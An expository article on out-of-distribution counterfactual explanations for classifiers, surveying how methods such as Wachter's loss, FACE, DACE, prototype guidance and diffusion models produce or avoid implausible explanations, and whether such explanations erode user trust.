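# Out-of-distribution counterfactual explanations and user trust in explainable AI

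## Counterfactual explanations and plausibility

A counterfactual explanation explains a classifier's decision by presenting a changed version of the input that the classifier would decide differently. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes using patterns it has learned from past cases. A bank might use one to approve or refuse loan applications. When the classifier refuses someone, the bank can offer a counterfactual explanation such as "If you had earned 1,000 dollars more, you would have got the loan." Counterfactual explanations have become one of the most active topics in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 distinct methods for computing them.

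Some counterfactual explanation methods return inputs that resemble no real case. For example, to explain why a loan was refused, a method might describe an approved applicant who is 19 years old and has spent 25 years in the same job. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does, and in particular about whether people who see such explanations stop trusting the system.

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) define counterfactuals formally in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*. Let *b* be the classifier and *I* the input to explain, with *b*(*I*) = *y*, where *y* might be the class "refused". Another input *I′* is a candidate counterfactual if *b*(*I′*) = *y′*, where *y′* is a contrasting class such as "approved". This condition restricts only the classifier's output, not how far *I′* lies from *I*, how many values differ between them, or whether anyone with the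 values in *I′* could exist. Methods differ largely in what they require on these points.

### Who uses them, and for what

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) popularised counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, which they wrote with the people affected by decisions in mind. In their standard example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have been approved at £45,000. The applicant may want to understand the decision. She may also want to contest it, and if income settled the matter, she can check whether the lender recorded hers correctly, where otherwise she might have to go through tens of thousands of items of stored data. Or she may accept the refusal but want a different answer next time, and she learns whether a pay rise would justify applying again. This last use depends on the lender keeping the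 same model, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could promise by contract to honour the terms of a counterfactual for a set period.

Developers and auditors use counterfactuals too. Delaney and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a round red postbox for a red traffic light. An engineer who learns that the car would not have made the mistake with a square postbox has a clue to the fault. Counterfactuals can also expose unintended dependencies. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. For one Black student with a low predicted grade, the counterfactual that raised the prediction to average changed the student's race to white and increased the exam score, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual reveals only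 some of a model's dependencies, so one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part.

These uses require different things from an explanation. Someone who plans to reapply needs a change she can make, while someone looking for an error in her records only needs to know which entries mattered. An engineer may learn most from a counterfactual that no customer could act on, if it exposes something strange in the model.

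### Why the form became popular

The technique predates the 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues, which cites earlier work by David Martens and Foster Provost. Martens and Provost explained why a program had classed a web page as "adult" by finding words whose removal would change the result. Wachter and colleagues added a general method, which searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, and drew on computer science, philosophy and law to argue for its use.

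The technical argument for counterfactual explanations was that they don't require anyone to explain the inside of the model. Even the small law-school network had 941 adjustable weights, and leading image classifiers at the time had more than ten million. A lay person can do nothing with a list of these numbers, and a company may not want to publish them. A counterfactual instead links a decision to outside facts, such as a person's income. The recipient needs no access to the model, though the person or company computing the counterfactual may need some. The Wachter method, for example, works efficiently because it can calculate how the output changes as each input value changes.

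Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes the relationships a model has learned, which may not hold in reality. They mention someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. If a lender's model had learned the same association, "had you been born in early January, you would have got the loan" would correctly explain its decision, even though the decision was foolish.

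Counterfactual explanations also resemble the way people explain things to one another. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) drew on research in the social sciences to argue that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" calls for one answer if the alternative was leaving it closed and for another if the alternative was opening the window. Philosophers call such explanations contrastive. A refused loan applicant likewise wants to know why the bank refused her rather than approving her, and "you earned 1,000 dollars too little" answers that question. Keane and colleagues contrast this with a factual explanation, in which the bank tells her that her profile resembles those of other people it has refused. That may be true, but it doesn't tell her what she could change.

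According to Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), contrastive explanations are also simpler and less mentally demanding for both the questioner and the explainer, because the explainer need only cite a difference between what happened and what did not. People also tend to choose alternatives similar to what happened, so they are more likely to ask "why is this a crow rather than a magpie?" than "why is this a crow rather than an emu?" In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Wachter and her two co-authors note the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben's objection that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrast without a special account. Even if the theory is right, it supports only the form of the explanation and does not settle which of the many possible counterfactuals a person would find helpful.

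Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contains no binding right to an explanation of an automated decision. It does require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", in a form they can easily understand. Wachter and colleagues claimed that counterfactuals would "meet and exceed" such duties without forcing companies to disclose their algorithms.

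Half of this is now out of date. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court found that the GDPR does give people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". Its view of what form the explanation should take is closer to that of Wachter and colleagues. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but the national court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a description of a counterfactual, though the judges do not use the word. They also require the information to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a company cannot satisfy the law with an account that is easy to follow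 but wrong.

According to Keane and colleagues, the legal argument assumes that people find counterfactuals intelligible, because otherwise counterfactuals would not meet a duty to inform people intelligibly. In 2021, they thought nobody had yet sufficiently shown this assumption to be true.

### The basic terms

For example, an applicant might be 24, earn $39,000, and have held her job for two years. Her application, as the classifier receives it, is the *query*, the original input whose classification needs explaining.

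*Proximity* is how close the counterfactual is to the query. A version of her application with an income of 40,000 dollars is closer to the query than one with 60,000. When more than one feature changes, measuring distance requires deciding how many dollars count as much as a year of employment. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the cases from the median value, and add up the results. If this deviation is 10,000 dollars for income and four years for time in a job, an extra 1,000 dollars adds 0.1 to the distance and an extra year adds 0.25. Other researchers measure distance differently, and the closest counterfactual under one measure may not be the closest under another.

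*Sparsity* is how few features differ between the query and the counterfactual. "Had you earned 1,000 dollars more" changes one feature, the fewest possible. Sparse counterfactuals are not always close to the query. Raising the applicant's income to 200,000 dollars also changes one feature, but by a large amount. Tiny adjustments to all twenty entries on a form may add up to a short distance, but the applicant still has twenty changes to take in.

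The *nearest unlike neighbour* is the real case closest to the query that belongs to another class. For our applicant, it would be the successful applicant in the bank's files who most resembles her, perhaps a woman of 26 who earns 43,000 dollars and has been in her job for three years. According to Delaney and colleagues, the earliest counterfactual methods used such neighbours as explanations. However, the files may contain nobody similar enough. The Wachter method avoids this problem by constructing artificial cases, which need not correspond to any real person.

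Real cases fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. A form will accept any age alongside any length of employment, but people cannot have worked for longer than they have been alive. The region where real cases lie is called the *data manifold*. For photographs this region is tiny, because almost every random arrangement of coloured pixels looks like static. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it is unlike the data from which the classifier learned; some authors call such inputs "off-manifold". The 19-year-old with 25 years in one job is an example. Each number is normal for a loan applicant, so checking each feature separately would not reveal that the combination is odd.

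A counterfactual can be very close to the query and still be OOD. Keane and colleagues show this with an EEG signal, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The nearest unlike neighbour in the dataset was within the distribution, at a distance of 38.29 from the query. The Wachter method produced an artificial signal only 3.88 away, with fewer changes, but it contained a sudden spike, and a statistical outlier test classified it as OOD. Wachter and colleagues themselves had written that when a counterfactual is computed from a close possible world, it is at least as important for that world to be possible as for it to be close.

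### Two senses of plausibility

Nearly everyone who proposes a counterfactual method says that its results are plausible, but they do not all mean the same thing. Delaney and colleagues sort the claims by whether they rest on closeness to the query, fit with the data, or resemblance to a typical member of the new class. Researchers usually check the claim with a formula that measures the property they designed the method to have, which Keane and colleagues note is circular. A method built to stay within the distribution will score well on a test of staying within the distribution, whether or not users find its results more believable.

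It therefore helps to distinguish *computational plausibility*, a formula's score of how well a counterfactual fits the training data, from *perceived plausibility*, how believable a person finds it. Keane and colleagues illustrate the difference with house prices. The query is a two-room house, and the counterfactual that would raise its predicted price is a house with 2.312 rooms. This counterfactual is very close to the query, and it would also score well on a formula that measures distance to the nearest real house, because an actual two-room house is only 0.312 of a room away. But 2.312 rooms would mean nothing to a buyer, whereas any buyer would immediately understand a three-room house, even though it is about three times as far from the query.

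A programmer can fix this case by requiring whole rooms. Other mismatches between formulas and human judgment are harder to fix, and some involve counterfactuals that may be OOD but look normal to people. For example, changing a few pixels can change an image classifier's answer without making a difference that a person can see. Wachter and colleagues suggest, informally, that such altered images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, in which case a strict enough formula would classify them as OOD. These images still make poor explanations, because the viewer cannot see what has changed. People may also find a counterfactual unconvincing even when it is inside the distribution. Keane and colleagues doubted that users would accept either of the two EEG signals, although one was a genuine recording.

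Experiments are therefore needed to show how well the scores match people's judgments, but there were few in 2021. Of the 100 methods surveyed by Keane and colleagues, only seven came with a user study that compared one method against another. Keane and colleagues also listed whether people can spot OOD counterfactuals at all as an open question.

They nonetheless argued firmly that a method that gives implausible explanations even some of the time will drive users away, because people tend to give up on an algorithm after seeing it err. A rival view is that the closest counterfactual serves users best, even if it resembles no real case, because it shows the smallest change that would have altered the decision. A third view is that an explanation must first be true to the model, a quality known as *faithfulness*. On this view, if the model would approve an impossible applicant, an explanation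 that swaps in a more believable one hides a fault that people ought to know about.

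## How methods produce counterfactuals unlike the data

The Wachter method's formula is a natural starting point because many later methods extend it. Delaney and colleagues describe the method as the field's recognised baseline, to which other researchers have added terms for sparsity, variety, causal knowledge or closeness to the data.

### The Wachter loss

The method searches for the input *I′* that makes a quantity known as the loss as small as possible:

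λ(*b*(*I′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*I*, *I′*)

Here *b*(*I′*) is the classifier's numerical output for the candidate counterfactual, and *y′* is the target output. For a loan, 0 might stand for refusal and 1 for approval. The first term is the squared difference between *b*(*I′*) and *y′*, which shrinks to zero as the candidate reaches the target. The second term is the distance between the query and the candidate, usually the sum of the scaled changes. The multiplier λ sets the penalty for missing the target relative to the penalty for a large change.

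Wachter and colleagues start from random values and use a standard optimiser of the kind used to train neural networks. At each step, it calculates how the loss would change if each feature rose slightly, then moves every feature a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the search settles too far from the target, they raise λ and continue. Because a search can also settle on values that don't give the lowest possible loss, they run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

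Suppose an applicant is 22 and has worked for three years, and the model approves anyone who has worked for at least ten. To make the features comparable, the distance divides changes in age by 10 and changes in years worked by 5. Changing only her years worked, from 3 to 10, gives a distance of 7/5 = 1.4 and produces a 22-year-old who has worked since she was 12. The nearest real applicant with an approval is 31 and has worked for 11 years, at a distance of 9/10 + 8/5 = 2.5. The model approves both, so the first term is zero and only the distances matter. The search returns the impossible person because 1.4 is less than 2.5.

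In the same example, the unchanged application has a distance of zero but misses the target by 1, so its loss is λ. It has the lowest loss when λ is below 1.4, and the impossible applicant has the lowest loss above that. No value of λ gives the real applicant the lowest loss, because λ is multiplied by zero for both the real and the impossible applicant.

Neither term depends on the data distribution except through the scaling, which measures how much each feature varies on its own but not which values occur together. Wachter and colleagues left out the scaling in their first trial on the law students, and even some individual values were unrealistic. One student with a grade-point average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and another student's counterfactual had an average of −1.6. Race, which the dataset records as 0 or 1, took values such as 0.3 and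 −1.0.

Wachter and colleagues fixed these faults by scaling the distance and trying each permitted value of race separately. In a second example, on diabetes risk, they also kept each feature within the range seen in the training data. None of this would help with the loan, because 22 years of age and ten years in work are each ordinary values. They acknowledge that their method treats features as independent, but argue that the errors someone looks for when checking her records may well be independent too. They add that an accurate model of how features affect each other is very hard to build and to explain to the public.

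### Three routes out of the distribution

The impossible applicant results from changing only one of two features that normally move together. The distance formula favors such changes because each additional changed feature adds to the total. Wachter and colleagues chose a sum of absolute changes partly because it tends to leave most features alone, which makes explanations short but also separates features that belong together.

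*Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) gives the example of a house valued below £500,000. A search might add bedrooms without adding floor area until the predicted price passes £500,000. Only one feature has changed, so the result may still be fairly close to houses in general. But houses that sell for more than £500,000 have more floor space as well as more bedrooms, so the result is unlike them. An OOD counterfactual can therefore pass a check that compares it with the whole dataset rather than with its target class.

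Methods produce similar results on real credit data. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, show an earlier method's recommendation for a client whom a model predicted would default. It raised her most recent payment from 80 to 6,010 but left her largest payment of the past six months at 110, which is contradictory. In signals, values at neighbouring moments depend on each other. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, point out that changing a value at one moment may require changing others to match, and that a method which ignores this can produce a heartbeat recording with an abrupt peak.

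OOD counterfactuals can also come from the classifier's behaviour where it had no training data. A classifier makes a prediction for every possible input, including inputs unlike its training data, and in empty regions little constrains that prediction. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, call such predictions "improvisations". They do little harm when the classifier only receives ordinary cases, but a counterfactual search moves through the whole input space and may stop in an empty region. Laugel and colleagues mention a customer who learns that she would get credit if her income were negative.

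A demonstration on measurements of iris flowers used only two features so that the result could be drawn. The classifier's setting was deliberately chosen to create two small pockets that were assigned to one species but contained no training flowers. For a flower near one of the pockets, two search methods both returned a counterfactual inside that pocket. This is an *unjustified counterfactual*, which cannot be joined to any correctly classified training case of its class without crossing a decision boundary, the line where the classifier's prediction changes. Such a counterfactual may be quite close to real cases of its class but separated from them by a strip belonging to another class.

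One of the two methods looks for the point, within a set distance of the query, that the classifier assigns to the new class with the highest probability. That point can still be unlike the data, because a classifier can be confident in regions where it had no training data. With a more conventional classifier for the same flowers, this method sometimes stopped far from every training case of the new class. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, warn that a borrower might make all the changes a counterfactual calls for and get the loan, but have a high risk of defaulting if the prediction came from a region with little data. The problem is worse when the query is itself unusual. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2026), in *Counterfactual generation for Out-of-Distribution data*, note that counterfactual methods often fail for OOD queries, since the examples they generate may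 be OOD too.

In images and signals, a search can reach the target without making any visible change. A 28-by-28-pixel picture of a digit contains 784 values, and changes too small to see in each of them can add up to a large change in the classifier's output. Computer scientists study this effect through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Wachter and colleagues observe that DeepFool, a well-known attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the class, which makes its result "a counterfactual by a different name". According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), these alterations exploit fragile features that the model uses but that do not correspond to any concept people would recognise.

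*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) states that searching for the closest input of another class yields an adversarial example. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) makes the more cautious claim that the closest counterfactual may look like an adversarial example, depending on the model, the loss and the penalty on changes. The cautious claim fits loan applications better, where a form has perhaps twenty entries and the person receiving the explanation can read every change.

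### Returning or adapting a real case

Each remedy brings the data back into the calculation but makes something else worse. Researchers have tested their methods on different data, models and measures, so it is hard to say which works best overall. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides a common test bed of 14 methods and 18 datasets. The methods include Wachter's and some of the approaches below.

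The simplest remedy is to return the nearest unlike neighbour. Because this is a real case, there is no doubt that such a person could exist. In the loan example, the bank would show the applicant the 31-year-old with 11 years in work. However, this counterfactual is further from her, at a distance of 2.5, and involves two changes instead of one. It also overstates how many years of work she needs, because the model would approve her at ten.

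*Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) therefore uses the neighbour as a starting point. Its method, Native Guide, works on signals such as heartbeat recordings. For a heartbeat classified as normal, it retrieves the most similar recording of a heart attack. It then uses importance weights from the network to find the stretch of that recording that contributes most to the classifier's decision. It copies a short stretch into the normal heartbeat and lengthens it until the classification changes. In the worst case, the stretch grows to the full length of the signal, and the method returns the neighbour unchanged. The method can also build a second explanation from the next-nearest neighbour.

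Copying a continuous stretch keeps adjacent moments together, which guards against isolated spikes. But a blend of two cases can still be unrealistic, even though the neighbour itself is guaranteed not to be. If a program adapted the loan application the same way, copying the most important feature first, it would give the 22-year-old the neighbour's 11 years in work and produce another impossible person. How well adaptation works therefore depends on copying related values together, which is easier in a signal, where they sit side by side, than on a form.

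### Staying where the data are dense

A programmer could exclude the impossible applicant with a rule that nobody starts work before 16. Artelt and Hammer (2020) point out in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* that writing such rules by hand takes a lot of time and knowledge of the field, which may not be available. Several methods instead use the data to estimate where real cases are common, and search for counterfactuals only there.

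FACE, the method of Poyiadzi and colleagues, requires more than a realistic end point. It also requires a realistic route from the query to the counterfactual. It works in four steps:

1. It treats every training case as a point in a network and links pairs of cases that lie within a chosen distance of each other. The user can remove links that describe forbidden changes, such as becoming younger.
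2. It gives each link a cost, equal to its length multiplied by a factor that grows as the data become sparser. In the published experiments this factor is the negative logarithm of the estimated density halfway along the link. A step through a region of density 0.01 therefore costs nearly seven times as much as an equally long step where the density is 0.5.
3. It selects as possible destinations the cases that the classifier assigns to the desired class with enough confidence and that lie in dense enough regions.
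4. It finds the cheapest path from the query to any of these destinations, using a standard shortest-path algorithm.

The loan applicant's path might run through a 25-year-old with six years in work and a 28-year-old with eight before reaching the 31-year-old. Poyiadzi and colleagues turned a handwritten zero into an eight through a series of real zeros that gradually changed shape.

FACE always ends at a training case, which Artelt and Hammer consider a major drawback where data are sparse. It may also find no path. In experiments on artificial data by Poyiadzi and colleagues, strict settings produced no counterfactual, looser settings produced a good one, and still looser settings produced a bad one, for all three ways of building the network. *DCFO* (2025), a study of how to explain why a program has flagged a case as an outlier, reports that FACE failed on this task, partly because outliers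 seldom have a dense path leading away from them. Storage is a further limit because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of cases, so a hundred thousand customers make ten billion ordered pairs. The experiments in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) used only a fraction of the data for this reason.

Artelt and Hammer still search for the closest counterfactual, but they require the density of the target class at that point to reach a chosen minimum, δ. The counterfactual can then be a new case rather than one taken from the data. In the loan example, it might be the same applicant later in life, aged 29 with ten years in work, at a distance of 0.7 + 1.4 = 2.1. This is closer than the real neighbour and no longer impossible.

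One method requires a counterfactual to lie where the estimated density of its class is at least a minimum, δ. It models each class as a set of overlapping clouds, each densest at its centre, and at any point counts only the cloud that contributes most. This can understate the estimated density but never overstate it, so any point that passes the test meets the minimum under the estimate. The acceptable points in each cloud form an ellipse. The method finds the closest acceptable point within each ellipse and returns the closest of these. For linear models, decision trees and some other classifiers, the search within each ellipse cannot get stuck on a point that is only locally the best. There is no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Setting δ too high may leave no solution, while setting it too low allows counterfactuals unlike the data.

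Artelt and Hammer also prove that all error-free classifiers have the same plausible counterfactuals, because the density condition alone determines them. One could compute these counterfactuals without using the classifier. Real classifiers make errors, but a weaker version of the theorem holds wherever the classifier correctly classifies the query and the nearest dense parts of the other classes. In those places the explanation describes the data and nothing specific to the model, which matters if explanations are meant to expose a model's faults.

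More recent methods replace the clouds with neural networks that can represent more complicated shapes. PPCEF, one of the methods in Furman and colleagues' collection, uses a normalising flow, a network that learns to assign a density to any input. Such networks need continuous inputs, so Furman and colleagues convert categories such as marital status into continuous values and convert them back afterwards.

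DACE, a method from 2020, changes how distance is measured. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (Nguyen Thanh, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues, 2025) explains that it combines the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations, so changing two related features together adds less distance than changing one alone. The local outlier factor compares the density of the data around a candidate with the density around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher value marks an outlier.

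The Mahalanobis distance alone is enough to correct the loan example. Suppose that age and years in work have a correlation of 0.8 and that the scales of 10 and 5 are their standard deviations. If *p* and *q* are the scaled changes in age and in years worked, the squared distance is (*p*² − 1.6*pq* + *q*²)/0.36. The ranking then changes as follows:

| Counterfactual | Sum of scaled changes | Mahalanobis distance |
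|---|---|---|
| Aged 22, 10 years in work | 1.4 | 2.33 |
| Aged 29, 10 years in work | 2.1 | 1.57 |
| Aged 31, 11 years in work | 2.5 | 1.72 |

The impossible applicant drops from first place to last. But correlation does not capture a gap in the middle of the data or a curved relationship, so DACE also needs the outlier factor.

The outlier factor makes DACE slow. DACE writes the whole problem as linear equations and inequalities and passes it to a solver, which finds the best solution exactly. To make this feasible, its designers had to simplify the Mahalanobis distance and compare each candidate with only one neighbour. Even then, the number of inequalities needed to identify that neighbour grows with the square of the number of reference cases. Nguyen Thanh and colleagues found a formulation that needs only two per case, so 200 cases require 400 inequalities instead of 40,000. On a dataset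 of home-equity credit lines, with a classifier made of 100 decision trees, the average solving time fell from 1,115 seconds to 243. That is still about four minutes per explanation, with only 20 reference cases representing a dataset of more than 10,000. Simpler classifiers took between one and twenty seconds. *FOCUS* (2019), which proposes a rival method, reports that DACE could not be run in some of the paper's settings and notes that a heavier outlier penalty leaves fewer counterfactuals to find.

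### Penalising departures from the data

A density condition excludes every candidate below the minimum density. A milder approach adds to the loss a penalty that grows as the candidate becomes less like the data. The contrastive explanation method (CEM) obtains this penalty from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. The autoencoder is trained only on real cases, so it reconstructs unfamiliar inputs much less accurately than familiar ones. CEM adds the squared reconstruction error to the loss, so a candidate that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly scores worse.

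Van Looveren and Klaise found a weakness in this approach. The autoencoder learns what inputs look like in general, regardless of class. In one of their examples, the search turned a handwritten 5 into a supposed 3 by changing a few pixels. The autoencoder could reconstruct the result well because it still looked like a 5. The house that had gained only bedrooms had the same problem.

The method also penalises distance from a class prototype. For each other class, it takes the codes of the training cases that the classifier assigns to that class, selects those nearest to the query's code, and averages them to form the prototype. It then picks the nearest prototype and adds to the loss the squared distance between that prototype and the candidate's code. The search now moves toward the middle of a group of real cases and does not stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes. With this penalty,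 another handwritten 5 became a recognisable 6. If no autoencoder is available, a real case from the other class can serve as the prototype.

Prototypes also make the search faster. When only a classifier's outputs are available, the method must estimate how the output responds to each pixel by raising and lowering that pixel slightly. For an image of a digit with 784 pixels, this takes 1,568 calls to the classifier at every step of the search. A prototype already gives the search a direction, so the method can drop the term that needs these estimates and call the classifier once per step to check whether the class has changed.

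The counterfactuals are less sparse as a result, and Van Looveren and Klaise report that sparsity often has to be reduced to get closer to the class. Artelt and Hammer raise the more basic objection that a penalty guarantees nothing. Other terms in the loss can outweigh it, so the result may be implausible or fail to change the decision. Users have to experiment with the weights of up to five terms and need a good autoencoder, which is hard to train on a small dataset.

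### Searching a generative model

The approaches so far search among all possible inputs and discourage or exclude the bad ones. A generative model, a network trained to produce new examples resembling its training data, can limit the search to inputs it can produce. REVISE, the method of Joshi and colleagues, uses a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder whose codes can also be used to generate new cases. It converts the query into a code, then repeatedly changes the code slightly, turns it back into a full case, and runs the classifier on the result until the decision changes. A penalty discourages moving far from the query. If part of a loan applicant's code represented her career stage, a small change there would raise her age and her years in work together.

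How realistic REVISE's counterfactuals are depends on how well its generative model has learned the data. In one of Joshi and colleagues' own examples, REVISE gave a credit client a most recent bill of 2,060 but a largest bill over the past six months of only 1,549, which is impossible. They suggest solving this by searching over the actual features, with explicit constraints and a penalty for leaving the data manifold, but that gives up the method's main idea. For images, *Clarity* (2022) describes REVISE's results as generally less noisy than those of methods that alter pixels directly, though some remain unrealistic.

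Delaney and colleagues list other drawbacks. A small change in the code can alter many features at once, so the counterfactuals may not be sparse. The rebuilt case can differ from the query in ways unrelated to the decision. The search also sometimes finds no counterfactual, as with 22% of handwritten digits in one test.

For images, most recent work uses diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. Training gradually adds noise to real images and teaches a network to remove it one step at a time. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used such a model in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* to show how a healthy person's retina might look with diabetic eye disease. They add noise to the original photograph but stop halfway to preserve its structure. As the model removes the noise, it pulls the image toward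 realistic retinas. At every step, the classifier also pulls the image toward the diseased class, and a distance penalty pulls it toward the original.

Using an ordinary classifier to guide the changes can produce an image that looks almost the same as the original, which is the adversarial problem again. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples guide the changes toward visible signs of disease, but they diagnose less accurately. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore trained one of each. They follow the adversarially trained classifier's direction, adjusting it where necessary to keep it within a set angle of the ordinary classifier's direction. As a result, the counterfactual partly reflects a model other than the one it explains.

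The diffusion model, trained on nearly 50,000 photographs, took a little over a minute to produce each counterfactual on a specialised graphics processor. Experts could not distinguish the counterfactual photographs from real ones, but they could still recognise artificial cross-sectional scans of the retina more often than chance.

Sevellec and colleagues attribute the slowness of diffusion methods to the guidance, which has to be recalculated at each of many steps. They describe how several of these methods work and what slows them down:

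- DiME runs a full noise-removal process inside every step of its search, so its cost grows with the square of the number of steps.
- FastDiME replaces that inner process with a single estimate and runs about 20 times faster, though its cost still grows with the number of steps.
- ACE creates an adversarial example and uses the diffusion model to turn the invisible alteration into a realistic, visible one. Creating the adversarial example adds to the cost of each step.
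- MaskDiME, from 2026, limits changes to one region of the image.

CounterFlow, Sevellec and colleagues' own method, does most of its computation during training. It pairs each training image with a similar one from another class, much as a nearest-neighbour method would, and trains a network to transform the first into the second. An extra training term rewards changes that lead the classifier to assign the new class. The trained network then converts a new image in one continuous transformation, without a search. Sevellec and colleagues report realistic results with a fraction of the usual computation, and their examples are small images of digits and everyday objects. The method only approximates the formal goal of finding the closest counterfactual above a minimum density, and no final step enforces either closeness or the minimum density. Because training uses the classifier's labels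 and outputs, explaining a different classifier requires training a new network.

*Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2025) applies diffusion to graphs, such as molecules and social networks, instead of images. A link in a graph either exists or does not, so a search cannot adjust it in small steps, as it can the brightness of a pixel. Bechtoldt and Bender report counterfactuals that stay within the distribution and differ little in structure from the query.

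### Changing the classifier

All these remedies leave the classifier unchanged. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead proposes generating counterfactuals during training and having the classifier learn from them. The aim is to make the classifier less likely to assign strange inputs to a class, so that its counterfactuals are plausible from the start. Only the people who train a model can do this, so it does not help an outsider explain an existing one. In tests, average measured implausibility fell by almost 60% on one dataset, but by only about 10% on three real tabular datasets and about 6% on handwritten digits. There was no significant effect on two others, including a well-known census dataset whose largely categorical data made it difficult to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training.

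## The view that implausible explanations drive users away

Most of these remedies make OOD counterfactuals rarer without eliminating them, so developers have to decide how many they can tolerate. Keane and colleagues think they can tolerate almost none, because people are prone to *algorithm aversion*. This is the tendency to stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative.

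Keane and colleagues make this point in a single sentence of their survey. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A method sometimes returns an implausible counterfactual.
2. The user notices that the counterfactual is implausible.
3. The user regards it as an error by the system.
4. People abandon algorithms that they have seen err.
5. A method that returns implausible counterfactuals some of the time will therefore lose its users.

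Keane and colleagues cite research showing that methods return such counterfactuals and that people abandon algorithms that err. They also assume that users regard implausible counterfactuals as errors, but they cite no evidence for this and leave open whether users notice them at all. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2021), published the same year and written partly by two members of the same team, called for extensive user tests to find out what users consider OOD and which formula best captures it.

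### What the survey counted

Keane and colleagues examined 117 papers. Thirty-six included a user study, but only 25 (21%) tested a specific counterfactual method on users. Seven of those 25 compared one method with another. The proportion of papers with user studies was falling as the field grew.

Most of the studies compared people who saw counterfactual explanations with people who saw no explanation. Counterfactuals usually did better, although some studies found that they took more mental effort and did not always beat other kinds of explanation. These comparisons cannot show whether people respond worse to an OOD counterfactual than to a plausible one. A group at the University of Ulm varied the number of features that changed and found that people preferred explanations with two or three changes to those with one, although many researchers had assumed that fewer changes are always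 better. Keane and colleagues' main complaint is that the field relies on untested intuitions like this one, but their own claim about what users will do when they see an implausible explanation is also untested.

Their argument also depends on how often a method produces bad explanations, and few papers reported this. Only 22 of the 100 methods came with results on *coverage*, the share of cases that a method or dataset can explain well. Definitions differed between papers. One that Keane and colleagues discuss applies to a dataset *C*:

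coverage(*C*) = |{*c′* in *C* : explains(*c*, *c′*) for some other *c* in *C*}| / |*C*|

Here explains(*c*, *c′*) means that *c′* is an acceptable counterfactual for *c*. If 150 of a bank's 1,000 past cases were each an acceptable counterfactual for at least one other case, coverage would be 15%.

The result depends on which counterfactuals count as acceptable. The 2020 paper that proposed this measure accepted any with at most two changed features, and Keane and colleagues suggest a limit of three as a rough standard for comparing methods. Neither limit would exclude the 22-year-old with ten years in work, because only one of her features has changed. Keane and colleagues therefore recommend also using the local outlier factor to count bad counterfactuals.

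### Why a low rate could still matter

Some users see many explanations, so even a method that rarely fails may eventually show them a bad one. If each explanation is implausible with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that a user sees at least one implausible explanation among *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 5%, someone who sees ten explanations has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one that is implausible. Keane and colleagues, citing Laugel and colleagues, report a rate as high as 36% for some methods. At that rate, the chance is about 99%.

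| Share of explanations that are implausible | After 1 explanation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 36% | 36% | 99% | Almost 100% |

If a single implausible explanation drove a user away, cutting the rate of such explanations from 36% to 5% would not be enough, because two users in five would still leave within ten explanations. People who use the system at work would be the most likely to leave, since an employee who handles refusals may see a hundred explanations in a month, whereas a loan applicant may see only one in her life.

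The calculation probably overstates the risk for two reasons. First, OOD counterfactuals are unlikely to be independent, because unusual queries tend to produce them. In the extreme case, if a method failed every time for 5% of users and never for the rest, only 5% of users would ever see an implausible explanation, however many explanations they read. Second, users may overlook some implausible explanations. If they noticed only half, the effective rate would drop from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of noticing at least one among ten explanations would fall from 40% to 22%.

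### The experiments on algorithm aversion

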